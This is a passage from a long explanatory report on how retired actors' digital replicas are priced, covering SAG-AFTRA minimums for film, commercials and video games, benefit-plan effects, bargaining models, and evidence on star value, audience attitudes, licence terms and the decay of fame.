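A retired actor who is well enough to work for a day can avoid the uncertainty by working briefly in the role. The 2023 memorandum gives the example of a performer hired for one day in a part that a weekly performer would once have played, with a replica used for the rest. The producer then pays for the replaced days at the performer's daily rate or scale, whichever is higher. Under the 2026 agreement, the actor doesn't need to sit for a scan, because a replica made from the film's footage also counts as employment-based. The producer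 owes nothing extra when the actor's existing fee would have covered the additional days, or when the producer alters a scene the actor performed, for example by moving the actor from the front seat of a car to the back.

#### Residuals

The cast earns no residuals from a film's first run in cinemas, only when it goes to television, streaming or another later market. Under some formulas, performers share a pool according to units that reflect how long they worked and what they earned. If the pool for one market were $200,000 and the replica accounted for one unit in a hundred, the retired actor would receive $2,000, more than the minimum fee.

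If a producer credits the replica with ten days instead of one, the actor's share of such a pool may therefore also grow. The 2023 memorandum includes the time and pay attributed to an employment-based replica in this calculation, but the agents' summary gives no formula for an independently created one.

#### Using the same replica in another film

Some actors will retire after a studio has made an employment-based replica of them. To reuse the replica in another film, the studio needs the actor's consent and must bargain separately for the use. It can't obtain that consent when it first hires the actor, with a narrow exception for planned series such as trilogies. In 2023, the minimum pay for this kind of reuse was already the day performer rate, plus residuals where applicable. The 2026 agreement extended roughly the same protection to independently created replicas.

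If the studio uses the replica in work that another SAG-AFTRA agreement covers, that agreement's minimums apply instead. For example, a studio that uses a film replica in a car advertisement must pay the commercials rate.

Well-paid actors are an exception. Schedule F of the film agreement covers performers who receive a large flat fee for a whole picture, and the 2023 memorandum requires no additional compensation for later use of a replica made during such a job. The producer still needs the actor's consent, so a star can refuse until the offer is good enough. But the union minimum gives a former leading actor less help than it gives someone who played a minor role.

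### Commercials

The 2025 commercials contract, which runs until 31 March 2028, doesn't divide replicas into categories as the film contract does. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary (2025), the contract's terms apply regardless of who made the replica and whether the source material came from a union commercial. A retired actor whose replica is made from old films therefore has the same minimum payment as an actor the advertiser has just scanned.

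The producer owes at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which the replica performs. A session fee is the payment for one recording or filming session. The multiple applies to the scale fee, not to what the actor used to charge, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). The producer also owes use fees for showing the commercial, and holding fees, which keep it available between runs and normally stop the performer from advertising a competitor.

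The extra half fee makes the minimum session payment higher for a replica than for an actor who comes to the studio for a single session. The extra half fee doesn't apply if the producer has already paid for the performance, for instance through a large guarantee that includes replica work. Advertisers can also recover part of the payment by counting one session fee towards use fees, according to DLA Piper's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025). DLA Piper's lawyers led the negotiations for the advertising industry.

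Suppose an advertiser puts a retired actor's replica on screen in one commercial and shows it on streaming platforms for 52 weeks. The on-camera session fee was about $783 under the previous contract, and rises of 5% in 2025 and 4% in 2026 bring it to roughly $855. The minimum then works out as follows:

1. The replica's performance costs 1.5 session fees, or about $1,283. (That this equals the film day rate is a coincidence.)
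2. A year of streaming use costs $10,000.
3. The advertiser subtracts one session fee, about $855, from the use fee.
4. The actor receives about $10,430, before any holding fees.
5. The advertiser pays another $2,450 or so in pension and health contributions, at 23.5%.

Advertisers and agencies that let the industry's Joint Policy Committee bargain for them contribute 19.95% instead, which would be about $2,080. Use fees would be $1,300 for a four-week run and $3,400 for a 13-week run. If the replica supplies only a voice, the streaming fees are a quarter lower.

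The amount an advertiser owes depends on the number of commercials as well as the length of the run. If the advertiser makes a second commercial with the same replica, it owes another 1.5 session fees and another set of use fees. A film producer, by contrast, may owe one day's pay for using a replica in twenty scenes.

Celebrities often sign one contract covering commercials, personal appearances, photographs and social media posts. If the only union-covered work in such a package is a commercial for websites, social media and unpaid YouTube, the parties treat 40% of the money as covered. On a $100,000 deal, the contribution to the benefit plans would be $9,400 instead of $23,500, while the actor's fee would stay the same.

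### Video games

The games agreement, which SAG-AFTRA members ratified in July 2025 and which runs until 31 October 2028, classifies digital replicas partly by their source material. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, an article by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes three kinds. A vocal digital replica generates new dialogue in the performer's voice, and a visual digital replica puts the performer's likeness into new scripted scenes. An independently created digital replica comes from non-union material, or from prompting a generative AI system with the performer's name.

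According to *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*, vocal and visual replicas have to come primarily from performances under the games agreement. A voice cloned from a retired actor's 1980s films does not come from game recordings, but union films are not non-union material either. The producer would most likely treat the voice as independently created, which in most cases means that the two sides must agree on a fee and can't rely on the line rate. An actor who wants the line rate would probably have to record most of the source material in new sessions for the game.

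For a vocal replica, the employer pays by the line for the dialogue that the software generates, with about ten words to a line. A part of 3,000 words is therefore 300 lines. At a hypothetical rate of $4 a line, the fee would be $1,200, and the benefit contribution would be $210, at the 17.5% rate in force since 31 October 2026. Scale rates have risen by 15.17% and then twice by 3% since ratification, so a minimum that was $100 before those increases is now about $122.

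Game performers don't receive film-style residuals. Instead, they get additional compensation based on how many sessions they record, for example $285 for each of the seventh to tenth sessions. A retired actor whose replica needs no new sessions would presumably get no additional compensation, which is a reason to ask for more at the start. The employer must report within 90 days of release which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, so the actor can at least check the figures.

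#### Speech that the game generates during play

Some games can generate a character's replies while someone is playing, as a chatbot does. The agreement calls this real-time generation, and an employer who plans to use it must say so when asking for consent.

Paying by the line makes little sense for live speech. If a million players each heard 50 new lines, the employer would owe $200 million at $4 a line, which no publisher would agree to pay. A report filed 90 days after release also could not include lines that players will hear years later. A licence for live speech therefore needs its own price, such as a flat sum for each year the feature stays switched on. An actor who lets a scripted-dialogue fee cover live speech too could end up supplying unlimited dialogue for the price of a short part.

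In January 2024, before it settled the main games agreement, SAG-AFTRA signed a deal with Replica Studios, which made synthetic voices. The deal let members license replicas of their voices to game developers through Replica. Members had to consent, and they could decline to have their voices used in new works. Several prominent voice actors objected that the union had not consulted them. Such a deal is attractive to a retired actor because the company finds the customers, as ElevenLabs does for Michael Caine.

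Another agreement with budget tiers covers independent games and defines a replica more simply. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024) describes a replica as a digital version of a performance that can generate material the performer never recorded.

### Pension and health cover

In these examples, the producer pays contributions to the union's benefit plans on top of the fee. These contributions don't automatically give a retired actor a larger pension or health insurance.

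To qualify for health cover, an actor must earn enough in a year from work that counts toward it. The threshold has been above $25,000 since 2021, and under the 2026 agreement it rises by 1% a year, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Even ten days' pay at the union minimum rate for a single film replica would fall far short of that.

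Eligibility for the health plan also depends on whether income counts as sessional earnings, which are pay for doing the work, or as residuals. In 2021, residuals stopped counting towards eligibility for members aged 65 or over who draw a union pension. Most retired actors with a replica to license are in that age group. Ed Asner, a former president of the Screen Actors Guild, was among those who sued over the plan's changes.

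An older member's eligibility for the health plan can therefore depend on whether the plan treats a replica fee as sessional. In commercials, the replica contract counts all such fees as gross compensation, so the advertiser must make contributions on them, but they may not count towards the member's eligibility. In the example above, nearly all the money is a use fee. In 2025 the union and the advertisers agreed to recommend that the plan's trustees treat use and holding fees from audio commercials as sessional earnings, which would help some retired voice actors if the trustees accept.

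Each pension plan's rules determine whether new contributions increase a pension that a member already draws, and whether replica income counts as a return to work. Those rules may soon change, because the union's two pension plans are due to merge by 1 January 2028. A retired actor should ask the plan for a written answer before signing, particularly if the fee is small, because earning $1,283 would not be worth disrupting a monthly pension.

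### When a producer would rather invent a face

Union minimums could lead producers to use invented, synthetic performers instead of real people, since synthetic performers have no agents and receive no residuals. SAG-AFTRA has responded to this risk differently in film and in advertising.

In the 2026 film and television agreement, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the production. They must notify the union and bargain before using one. A digital replica may count as human performance for this purpose, so the producer must show that the synthetic performer adds significant value over a replica as well as over an actor on set.

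For example, a producer might argue that no actor or stunt performer could do a dangerous fall safely. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the union would then ask why a member's digital replica couldn't take the fall instead of a synthetic performer. He thinks that the two technologies can do much the same things, and that the main difference is that a real performer consents to a replica and is paid for it. On that view, a producer would have few purely technical reasons to choose a synthetic performer.

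The agreement does not define "significant additional value", so arbitrators may have to. If they find against the producer, damages can exceed what a human would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is a serious delay for a production with a booked stage and crew.

SAG-AFTRA had been expected to seek a simpler remedy called the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-made actress Tilly Norwood. It would have required a producer who used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a union member would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP refused because its members' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

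Advertisers accepted something similar a year earlier. If a commercial includes at least one human performer on camera, a producer who adds a synthetic performer must pay the benefit funds 1.5 session fees, the benefit contributions on those fees and, where applicable, scale use and holding fees. A replica costs about the same at union scale, so an advertiser would save little in union payments by inventing a performer instead of using a retired actor's likeness. If every performer in the commercial is synthetic, however, the parties only have to bargain over the contribution.

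These rules should raise demand for replicas somewhat, but retired actors may get only a small part of it. For a dangerous fall, the obvious choice is a replica of the actor already in the role. Retired actors gain more when a producer wants a particular kind of older face and could otherwise have invented one. The rules make little difference when a producer wants a specific famous star, because an invented face would not have been acceptable anyway.

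Producers can also get around the film test. The union defines a synthetic performer as having no human voice, so an invented face with a real actor speaking the lines appears to fall outside the definition.

Union agreements have separate rules for prompting AI with a real performer's name. If a film producer names an actor and a facial feature in a prompt, and the invented character has that actor's recognisable eyes or mouth, the producer must get the actor's consent and bargain over a fee. In commercials, using a performer's name, picture or recording in a prompt to create a synthetic performer requires consent and at least one session fee, about $855 for on-camera work. A full replica requires 1.5 session fees, so advertisers have some reason to argue that a character only resembles the performer.

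### Who has no minimum

A union minimum binds only producers who have signed the relevant agreement. NetEase did not have to follow SAG-AFTRA's scale when it licensed Joey Wong's face, and the Chinese director who offered Dai Zongqi 500 yuan for a year broke no union rule. The American film minimum is about 8,700 yuan, roughly 17 times that offer.

SAG-AFTRA's membership rules prohibit members from consenting to the use of their replicas in work that no union contract covers. These rules may still bind a retired actor, so one who has kept up their membership should speak to the union before signing with a non-union company.

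British actors have no equivalent terms at home. After SAG-AFTRA's members approved the 2026 agreement, Equity announced that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries*. Until Equity wins such terms, a retired British actor dealing with a British producer depends mostly on their own contract.

Union minimum rates cover only some phone dramas in the United States. SAG-AFTRA published an agreement for these dramas in February 2026, with minimum day rates and benefit contributions (James, 2026, *SAG AFTRA Releases Vertical Series Agreement for Microdrama Productions*). But an AMPTP company that makes a phone drama can instead use the union's older new media terms, under which the rate is negotiable.

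Some uses fall outside the minimum even in a union film. A replica that plays the actor as himself does not meet the definition of an independently created one, so no minimum day rate applies to a retired star's comic cameo of that kind. The actor's right of publicity may still give them grounds to object. Producers also need no consent under the agreement for uses that the US Constitution's free-speech clause protects, which can include satire, docudrama and biography, so the actor has little leverage to negotiate a fee for those uses.

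The agreements set no price for training AI on old films either. If a studio is paid to license union performances to an outside company for training a publicly available generative system, the 2026 film and television agreement requires the studio to tell SAG-AFTRA and, if asked, to discuss remuneration, "if any". A retired actor with dozens of films in such a deal may therefore receive nothing.

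## What sets the price above the minimum?

A retired actor who can afford to refuse has a lowest fee they will accept, and every buyer has a highest fee they will pay. The buyer's highest fee is the extra profit this likeness would bring compared with the best substitute, minus the cost of making the replica. The actor's lowest fee covers possible harm to their reputation and any later licences the deal would rule out, but almost no working time. If the buyer's highest fee is above the actor's lowest, they can agree on a fee between the two. A union minimum changes that fee only when it is higher than what they would otherwise have agreed.

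### A bargaining model

The buyer's substitutes usually include another actor, a sound-alike and a synthetic performer. Let *V* be the project's profit with the replica, before the cost of the replica and the actor's fee. Let *C* be the extra production cost, and *A* the profit from the best substitute once the buyer has paid for it. Then:

- buyer's highest price = *V* − *C* − *A*
- actor's lowest price = *R* + *L* + *T*

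Here *R* is the expected cost of damage to the actor's reputation, *L* is the income from later licences that the deal would prevent, and *T* is the value of the actor's time. For a working star, *T* can be most of the total, because a star who spends two months on one film can't spend them on another. For a retired actor, *T* may be the value of a few days spent reading scripts and watching cuts.

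Take an insurance company that wants the retired star of a detective series to front a campaign. Every figure in this example is invented.

| Who fronts the campaign | Profit before the costs in the next column | Production and performer | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star's replica | $2,000,000 | $400,000, plus the star's fee | $1,600,000, less the fee |
| A working actor of similar age | $1,300,000 | $250,000 | $1,050,000 |
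| A sound-alike and lookalike | $1,400,000 | $550,000, including the likely cost of a lawsuit | $850,000 |
| A synthetic performer | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 |

The working actor is the best substitute, so the insurer should pay the star at most $550,000. The star sees a 10% chance that the campaign will cause $600,000 of harm, an expected loss of $60,000. They also expect to lose $80,000 in work for other insurers and value their time at $10,000, so their lowest price is $150,000, or about $167,000 if an agent takes 10%.

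If we leave out the agent, the two sides have $400,000 to divide. Economists often assume an equal split when neither side has an advantage, which would give a fee of $350,000. An insurer with a fixed launch date may have to concede more, and so may an actor who needs money for medical care. A second bidder helps the actor a great deal. If a bank would pay $450,000 for the same months, the insurer has to offer more.

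The price depends on what the working actor would bring in, as well as on the star's fame. If that amount rises from $1.3 million to $1.6 million, the most the insurer would pay falls from $550,000 to $250,000, even though the star is just as famous.

The 10% chance of harm is the least certain figure here. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025), a study of voice actors, notes that other people can keep reusing and repurposing a voice once its owner has shared it. It cites a voice actor who found clones of her voice using foul language. An open-ended licence therefore needs a much larger allowance for *R* than a licence for one advertisement.

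### Do stars raise a film's takings?

In film, the best evidence of what a star is worth to a buyer covers only stars who perform in person. They also help to attract investors and publicise the film, whereas a replica needs someone else to do the acting and can't give interviews. The figures are therefore best treated as a rough ceiling on what a replica might add.

In *Information, Blockbusters, and Stars*, Ravid (1999) studied almost 200 films from the early 1990s. Films with stars earned more revenue on average, but regressions that accounted for other differences between films showed that any large budget was associated with higher revenue. In the working-paper version, *Information, Blockbusters and Stars?*, Ravid found no link between stars and return on investment and interpreted this as support for "rent capture", meaning that stars charge about as much as they add.

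Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data because stars choose promising scripts, as an article on Netribution notes, and studios cast stars in films they already expect to do well. Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School partly avoided this problem in a 2007 study of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, an online game in which players use pretend money to bet on how much a film will take in its first four weeks. She measured how a film's price in the game changed in the week when casting news came out, using 1,258 announcements about 602 stars and 496 films.

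News that a star had joined a film raised its box-office forecast by an average of $2.9 million, and the 36 announcements of bad news, such as a star dropping out, lowered it by $3.2 million. A star's arrival raised the forecast more when the rest of the cast was already strong. But the film companies' real share prices showed no significant gain, and Elberse told The Harvard Crimson that the star's salary offset the extra revenue. Cinemas also keep roughly half of ticket sales, so an extra $3 million at the box office might support a fee of $1.5 million at most, not counting revenue from later markets.

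*Empirical Generalizations on the Impact of Stars* gives a larger estimate. It combined 172 results from 61 earlier studies and then analysed 1,545 films. After adjusting for stars' choice of projects, it found that a commercially successful star added $12.46 million at the box office. Stars with artistic success brought no statistically significant premium. Differences in who counts as a star probably explain much of the gap between $3 million and $12 million, since Elberse included anyone with two leading roles in major studio films.

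Neither average fits a retired actor well. Studies of this kind usually measure commercial success by recent films, which a long-retired actor doesn't have. Artistic standing may last longer. According to Cambridge Judge Business School (2017), a star's popularity raises a film's opening-weekend takings but quickly loses its effect, while artistic recognition has a steady effect throughout the run. But the actor earned that recognition by acting, and a stand-in or software does the acting for a replica. A replica may also be worth less to a producer who hopes for awards, because the Oscars now accept only acting demonstrably performed by humans (Hannan, 2026, *AI & the Film Industry*).

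There are still no box-office results for films in which a replica plays a large part. *As Deep as the Grave*, which features Val Kilmer's replica, could provide some, but it had not been released by 3 December, when ABC News published *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026). According to Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, some early viewers of the clip found it impressive and others found it soulless.

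### Do endorsements raise sales?

Advertisers have somewhat firmer evidence, though it concerns athletes who were still competing. Elberse and Verleun, in *The Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements*, found that signing an athlete raised a brand's sales and the company's share price. Roberto (2011), in *Advertising*, puts the average rise in sales at about 4%. Progressive Grocer's *How Athletic Endorsements Impact CPG Sales* reports a related analysis of 347 deals by Elberse and the research company Nielsen, which found sales 4% above expectations after six months.

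For a brand with $50 million in annual sales and a 40% margin, a 4% rise in sales over a full year adds $800,000 in profit. The brand would subtract the cost of making the replica and the profit a cheaper presenter would have added, so the most it could pay the star is well below $800,000.

Part of the athletes' value came from winning. Sales and share prices jumped with each major achievement, although the effect on sales shrank over time. A similarly titled study, *Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements*, used random changes in Tiger Woods's form to isolate his effect on sales of Nike golf balls, and found it substantial. A retired actor no longer has such achievements, and the nearest equivalent would be an old film that suddenly finds a new audience.

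*Endorsement Earnings for Superstar Athletes* acknowledges that research on endorsements is somewhat mixed, but the research generally treats them as "fair-value contracts" at worst, in which the company gets back about what it pays. Ravid and Elberse found much the same in film. In the model's terms, stars seem to take most of the gain. But the stars in these studies often had rival offers, so a retired actor with only one interested buyer should expect less.

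### Do audiences want replicas?

Many people say they dislike digital likenesses of actors. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 American adults which uses of AI they found acceptable in making a film, and their answers varied a lot by use and by age.

| Use of AI | All adults: acceptable / unacceptable | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating voiceover for narration | 42% / 39% | 31% / 57% | 48% / 30% |
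| De-ageing an actor | 38% / 40% | 46% / 36% | 31% / 47% |
| Re-creating a dead actor | 18% / 59% | 23% / 61% | 13% / 64% |

Older people are the most likely to remember a retired star. They were fairly comfortable with AI-generated narration but disliked de-ageing, which suggests that an audiobook is easier to sell to a star's own fans than a film that makes the star look 30 again. The age groups each had only 200 to 300 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, also reports considerable opposition to AI in entertainment among young people who use it themselves.

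The YouGov questions didn't cover a living, retired actor who had agreed to a replica. In a survey that The Blaze reported, 53% of respondents were uncomfortable with a replica of a dead actor and 27% were comfortable, and the figures for a living actor were nearly identical. For a wholly fictional AI actor, 49% were uncomfortable and 30% were comfortable. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) also found the greatest discomfort with replicas and synthetic performers, although about a third of respondents were indifferent to AI in production.

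If viewers dislike replicas and synthetic performers about equally, the working actor becomes a stronger substitute for both. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) offers a simple way to model this dislike. It assumes that a viewer values AI-labeled content at a fraction *f* of its underlying quality, between 0 and 1. In the insurance example, an *f* of 0.8 would cut the replica's $2 million to $1.6 million. The insurer's highest price would drop from $550,000 to $150,000, which is the actor's lowest price, so a 20% discount would eliminate the gain from the deal. Hiding the replica is also risky, because the paper's model adds a further penalty when a platform catches someone who failed to disclose AI.

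People's behavior can differ from their answers to pollsters. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, in which disclosing that an influencer was AI reduced clicks and short video views. More human-looking influencers attracted more engagement, but disclosure hurt the highly realistic ones most. These influencers were AI-generated, so the results may not apply to the likeness of a familiar actor.

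*Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found in two customer service experiments that people judged an online agent more capable and trustworthy when it looked like a celebrity, and reacted less badly to its mistakes, even though its actual performance was the same. *Emotional Responses to Digital Resurrections* (Aboulnasr and Song, 2025) found in two studies of advertisements with dead celebrities that viewers who felt deceived thought less of the brand and were less inclined to buy. A living actor can reduce that risk by saying publicly that they approved the advertisement, and a buyer should be willing to pay for such a statement.

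Dislike of synthetic performers can also raise the star's price, because it makes them a worse substitute for the star. In a British survey, YouGov (2026) found that 78% of 2,012 adults would trust a brand less if it used AI-generated actors. Advertisers most need to know whether these adults would make an exception for a star who consented, and could test this cheaply with two versions of the same advertisement.

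### Buyout, royalty or guarantee

Two contracts with the same average payment can carry very different risks. In a buyout, the buyer makes a single payment for all agreed uses, loses money if the project fails and keeps the whole gain if it succeeds. A royalty pays the actor a share of receipts, so both do worse if the project fails. A guaranteed minimum plus a share gives the actor some money whatever happens, but a smaller share of receipts than a royalty alone.

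The next table uses a hypothetical film that usually flops but very occasionally makes a fortune. The actor can choose a $200,000 buyout, a royalty of 4.4% of receipts, or a $100,000 guarantee plus 3% of receipts above $2 million.

| Result | Chance | Receipts | Buyout | Royalty | Guarantee plus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flop | 80% | $1 million | $200,000 | $44,000 | $100,000 |
| Modest success | 15% | $5 million | $200,000 | $220,000 | $190,000 |
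| Hit | 5% | $60 million | $200,000 | $2,640,000 | $1,840,000 |
| Average | | $4.55 million | $200,000 | about $200,000 | about $200,000 |

Four times in five, the royalty pays less than a quarter of the buyout. A studio with dozens of films can hope that a hit will cover the flops, but a retired actor may have only one licence. Real film revenue is even less predictable than these odds suggest. De Vany and Walls found in *Uncertainty in the movie industry* that rare blockbusters dominate the average and that revenue forecasts have "zero precision". An actor therefore has reason to distrust a producer who offers a small guarantee and a confident estimate of the royalties.

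A buyout is risky because it can cover uses that nobody has thought of yet. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a catalogue of harms from speech generators, includes the case of Greg Marston, a voice-over artist who signed a contract in 2005 without realising that it permitted unlimited AI use of his voice. IBM later sold a clone of it, and Marston found other companies offering his voice on their websites. Neither side could have set a sensible price for those uses in 2005. The risk is much lower if the buyout covers one named campaign and ends on a fixed date.

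A royalty can be worth little if the contract defines the money to be shared too narrowly. Paramount maintained that *Coming to America* (1988), which took more than $280 million worldwide, had made no net profit, and the writer Art Buchwald had to go to court over his share. A percentage of gross receipts is harder to shrink than a percentage of profit, but it still pays nothing when the product is free, as with the *Odyssey* audiobook that Michael Caine's replica narrates. A fee for each hour of finished audio would suit such a project better.

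An actor can't tell from the outside how often a company has run a voice model. A royalty clause therefore needs audit rights that go further than the usual inspection of accounts:

- Regular statements should count uses of the replica as well as money received.
- The actor's accountant should be able to inspect the software's generation logs along with the books, for two or three years after each statement.
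- The same right should cover any company to which the licensee passes the replica. Marston's case shows why.
- If the audit finds an underpayment above a set level, say 5%, the licensee should pay for the audit and add interest.

An audit can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the right to one is worth little on a small licence. On a $5,000 licence, the actor would usually do better with a flat payment and a short term. On larger deals, a guaranteed payment plus a share suits most retired actors best, provided the guaranteed payment alone exceeds the lowest price they would accept.

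### What exclusivity is worth

A working actor can only be in one place at a time, which limits how many advertisements they can make, but a digital replica can appear in fifty campaigns in the same week. An advertiser that wants the star to represent its brand will therefore often pay extra for a promise that the star won't appear in other companies' advertisements.

The premium for exclusivity has to cover the income the actor expects to lose from other licences. If the detective star expects two more offers of $100,000, each with a 60% chance of going through, full exclusivity costs the star an expected $120,000. The insurer will pay that only if exclusivity adds at least that much to its profit. It might not care whether the star also appears in a video game. Exclusivity for insurance alone costs the actor much less and gives the insurer most of what it wants, so it usually suits both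 better.

Duration affects the price as much as scope does. The actor should ask for a separate payment for each year of exclusivity, including years when the advertiser doesn't use the replica. Otherwise the advertiser can pay once and stop the actor from licensing the replica elsewhere while it decides whether to use it.

### Why selling to everyone can lower the price

The economist Ronald Coase explained in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) why even a seller with no competitors may be unable to keep a high price. His example was a person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner would gain by selling more at a lower one, and then more again. Buyers who expected this would refuse to pay the high price. If they were patient enough, the price would fall at once to the competitive level.

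The same thing could happen to an actor who sells perpetual licences. Imagine three advertisers who value a licence at $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000. An actor who could credibly promise to stop after two sales would charge $300,000 each and earn $600,000. Without that promise, the advertisers expect the actor to cut the price to $100,000 eventually to sell to the third, so the first two wait. All three then pay $100,000, and the actor earns only $300,000.

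Coase's remedies included leasing the land, which removes the owner's reason to cut the price later. A fixed-term licence is a kind of lease, so Joey Wong's three-year contract with NetEase avoids much of the problem.

The comparison with land is weak in other ways too. An advertiser with a Christmas campaign can't wait until February for a discount. Contracts are usually secret and each use is different, so an actor can charge one buyer far more than another. Every new licence also carries some risk to the actor's reputation, which stops the price from falling to nothing.

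The biggest difference between land and a likeness is that selling one licence can make the others less valuable. A face that appears in fifty advertisements may lose its appeal in all of them, so an actor who accepts every offer can lower the value of the likeness even if no buyer considers waiting for a lower price. Fear of that loss may also help the actor, because it gives buyers a reason to believe that the actor will stop selling. Occasionally a licence makes later ones more valuable, as when a successful game brings a forgotten star back to public attention and the next buyer has to pay more.

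### Will a few famous names take most of the money?

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why small differences in talent can produce huge differences in income. Audiences don't see several mediocre performers as a good substitute for one excellent one. Recording and broadcasting let the best performer reach millions of people with little more effort than reaching a few hundred. When both conditions hold, the best can serve most of the market, and people who are nearly as good earn far less.

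Replicas strengthen the second condition, since the star no longer has to give a new performance. Athletes' endorsement income shows how lopsided such a market can become. *Endorsement Earnings for Superstar Athletes* cites an estimate of $1.6 billion a year, with more than 70% going to 100 athletes, an average of over $11 million each. Most people who list a face on ActID or a voice with ElevenLabs earn little, which fits the same pattern.

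Rosen's theory is about talent, however, and buyers of a replica mostly pay for recognition. Mapping Contemporary Cinema suggests that fame is arguably the main factor in which dead actors film-makers bring back. Another economist, Moshe Adler, argued in 1985 that stars can emerge without superior talent, because people enjoy following performers whom their friends also know. His account fits replicas better, and it suggests that a skilled character actor whose name few people remember will gain little from the technology.

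Fame is often local, which should spread the money somewhat. Joey Wong is worth far more to a Chinese game company than most retired Hollywood leads, and there are similar stars in Mumbai, Lagos and Seoul. Most likely, a few hundred actors, each popular in a particular country or with a particular generation, will be paid well, and the rest will get very little. The best-known retired actors will also face growing competition from dead celebrities, who already make up most of ElevenLabs' catalogue of famous voices.

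### Do retired stars take work from other actors?

Khoriaty argues in *Artificial Actors* that digital likenesses take roles from other actors. Khoriaty says that a young actor lost the chance to play Tom Hanks's character in *Here* when Robert Zemeckis used AI to make Hanks look younger, and that James Earl Jones's recreated voice leaves no opening for anyone else to voice Darth Vader. The actor Kristen Schaal objected to the Kilmer film in blunter terms, quoted in Daily Dot (2026): "give the F'ing jobs to the LIVING."

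The film's director, Coerte Voorhees, replied in effect that no other actor had lost the part. "It was very much designed around him," he told New York Daily News (2026). Kilmer's daughter supported the project. Daily Dot, though hostile to the film, doubted that anyone would have heard of it without the replica. If so, the replica may have helped the rest of the cast by bringing their film some attention.

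Under the bargaining model, a replica displaces a working actor when that actor was the buyer's best alternative, which is a reasonable way to judge such cases. In the insurance example, an actor of the star's age loses a campaign. Without Jones's permission, Lucasfilm would most likely have hired an impressionist, so Khoriaty has a point about Vader. When the alternative is a synthetic performer or no project at all, no actor loses the role. Producers have a motive to say that a part was written for the star, and outsiders can rarely check.

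Replicas also create some work for stand-ins, who are usually working actors. But a stand-in may earn only the union minimum while the star gets the larger fee and the credit, and newer video generators don't need a stand-in. Any loss of roles comes at a bad time. Hannan reports that production jobs in Los Angeles fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, a decline that began well before replicas were common.

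## How long does a likeness keep earning?

A famous actor's likeness can earn money for decades after the actor retires, but a buyer usually has good reason to pay mainly for the first ten years, because interest in most famous people fades and money that arrives in thirty years is worth little today. The price of a long licence therefore depends heavily on how quickly income from a retired actor's likeness shrinks, which hardly anyone has measured.

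### Valuing an income that shrinks

The present value of a future payment is the amount of money that would be worth as much today. At a discount rate of 10%, $110,000 due in a year has a present value of $100,000. The rate reflects what the recipient could earn by investing elsewhere and the risk that the payment never comes.

Suppose a likeness brings in *R* now, after costs, and the income then shrinks by a share *d* every year. With a discount rate of *r*, the payment due in *t* years is worth *R* × ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*))<sup>*t*</sup> today. Adding up all the payments, without end, gives a short formula:

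value = *R*(1 + *r*)/(*r* + *d*)

For an income of $100,000 and a discount rate of 10%, it gives these values:

| Yearly decline | Value of all payments | Share in the first ten | Value of everything later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $846,000 | 72% | $241,000 |
| 10% | $550,000 | 87% | $74,000 |
| 25% | $314,000 | 98% | $7,000 |

At a 10% decline, the first ten payments are worth $476,000, and a buyer should pay at most about 16% more, or $74,000, for a perpetual licence than for a ten-year one. Few actors should accept that sum for giving up the right to refuse or reprice uses from year eleven onwards, along with the profit if an old film comes back into fashion. At a 3% decline, the later payments add about 40%, so a buyer who insists on a perpetual licence may simply expect the likeness to keep earning.

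The two sides will often disagree about *d*. If they agree to a ten-year licence and negotiate again when it ends, they can put off most of that argument until they know how well the likeness has kept earning.

### How fast does fame fade?

*The Universal Decay of Human Collective Memory* (Candia-Castro-Vallejos, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to measure the decline. It counted visits between July 2016 and June 2017 to the Wikipedia pages of leading tennis and basketball players and of Olympic athletes with more than three gold medals. It then compared those whose careers had begun recently with those who had started long ago. It did the same for 14,633 films, using YouTube views of their trailers.

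Their model has two kinds of memory. People talk about someone for a while, which the researchers call communicative memory, *u*. Books, recordings and web pages preserve a cultural memory, *v*. Talk dies away at a rate *p* and turns into records at a rate *k*, while interest in the records fades at a slower rate *q*:

- d*u*/d*t* = −(*p* + *k*)*u*
- d*v*/d*t* = *ku* − *qv*

If all the attention starts as talk, at a level *N*, total attention after *t* years is

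*S*(*t*) = *N*/(*p* + *k* − *q*) × [(*p* − *q*)e<sup>−(*p* + *k*)*t*</sup> + *k*e<sup>−*qt*</sup>]

The first term in the brackets soon becomes negligible, while the second declines more slowly. This curve fitted the data better than one with a single constant rate of decline. The decline changed from fast to slow after roughly 5 to 10 years for films and 15 to 30 years for athletes.

The 15 to 30 years are counted from near the start of a tennis or basketball player's career, so they don't show how long fame lasts after retirement. Candia-Castro-Vallejos and colleagues attribute the long first phase partly to athletes continuing to win for about 20 years. The data also compare different people at one moment rather than following anyone through retirement. Visiting a Wikipedia page is free, so page views don't show how much people would pay to see a likeness.

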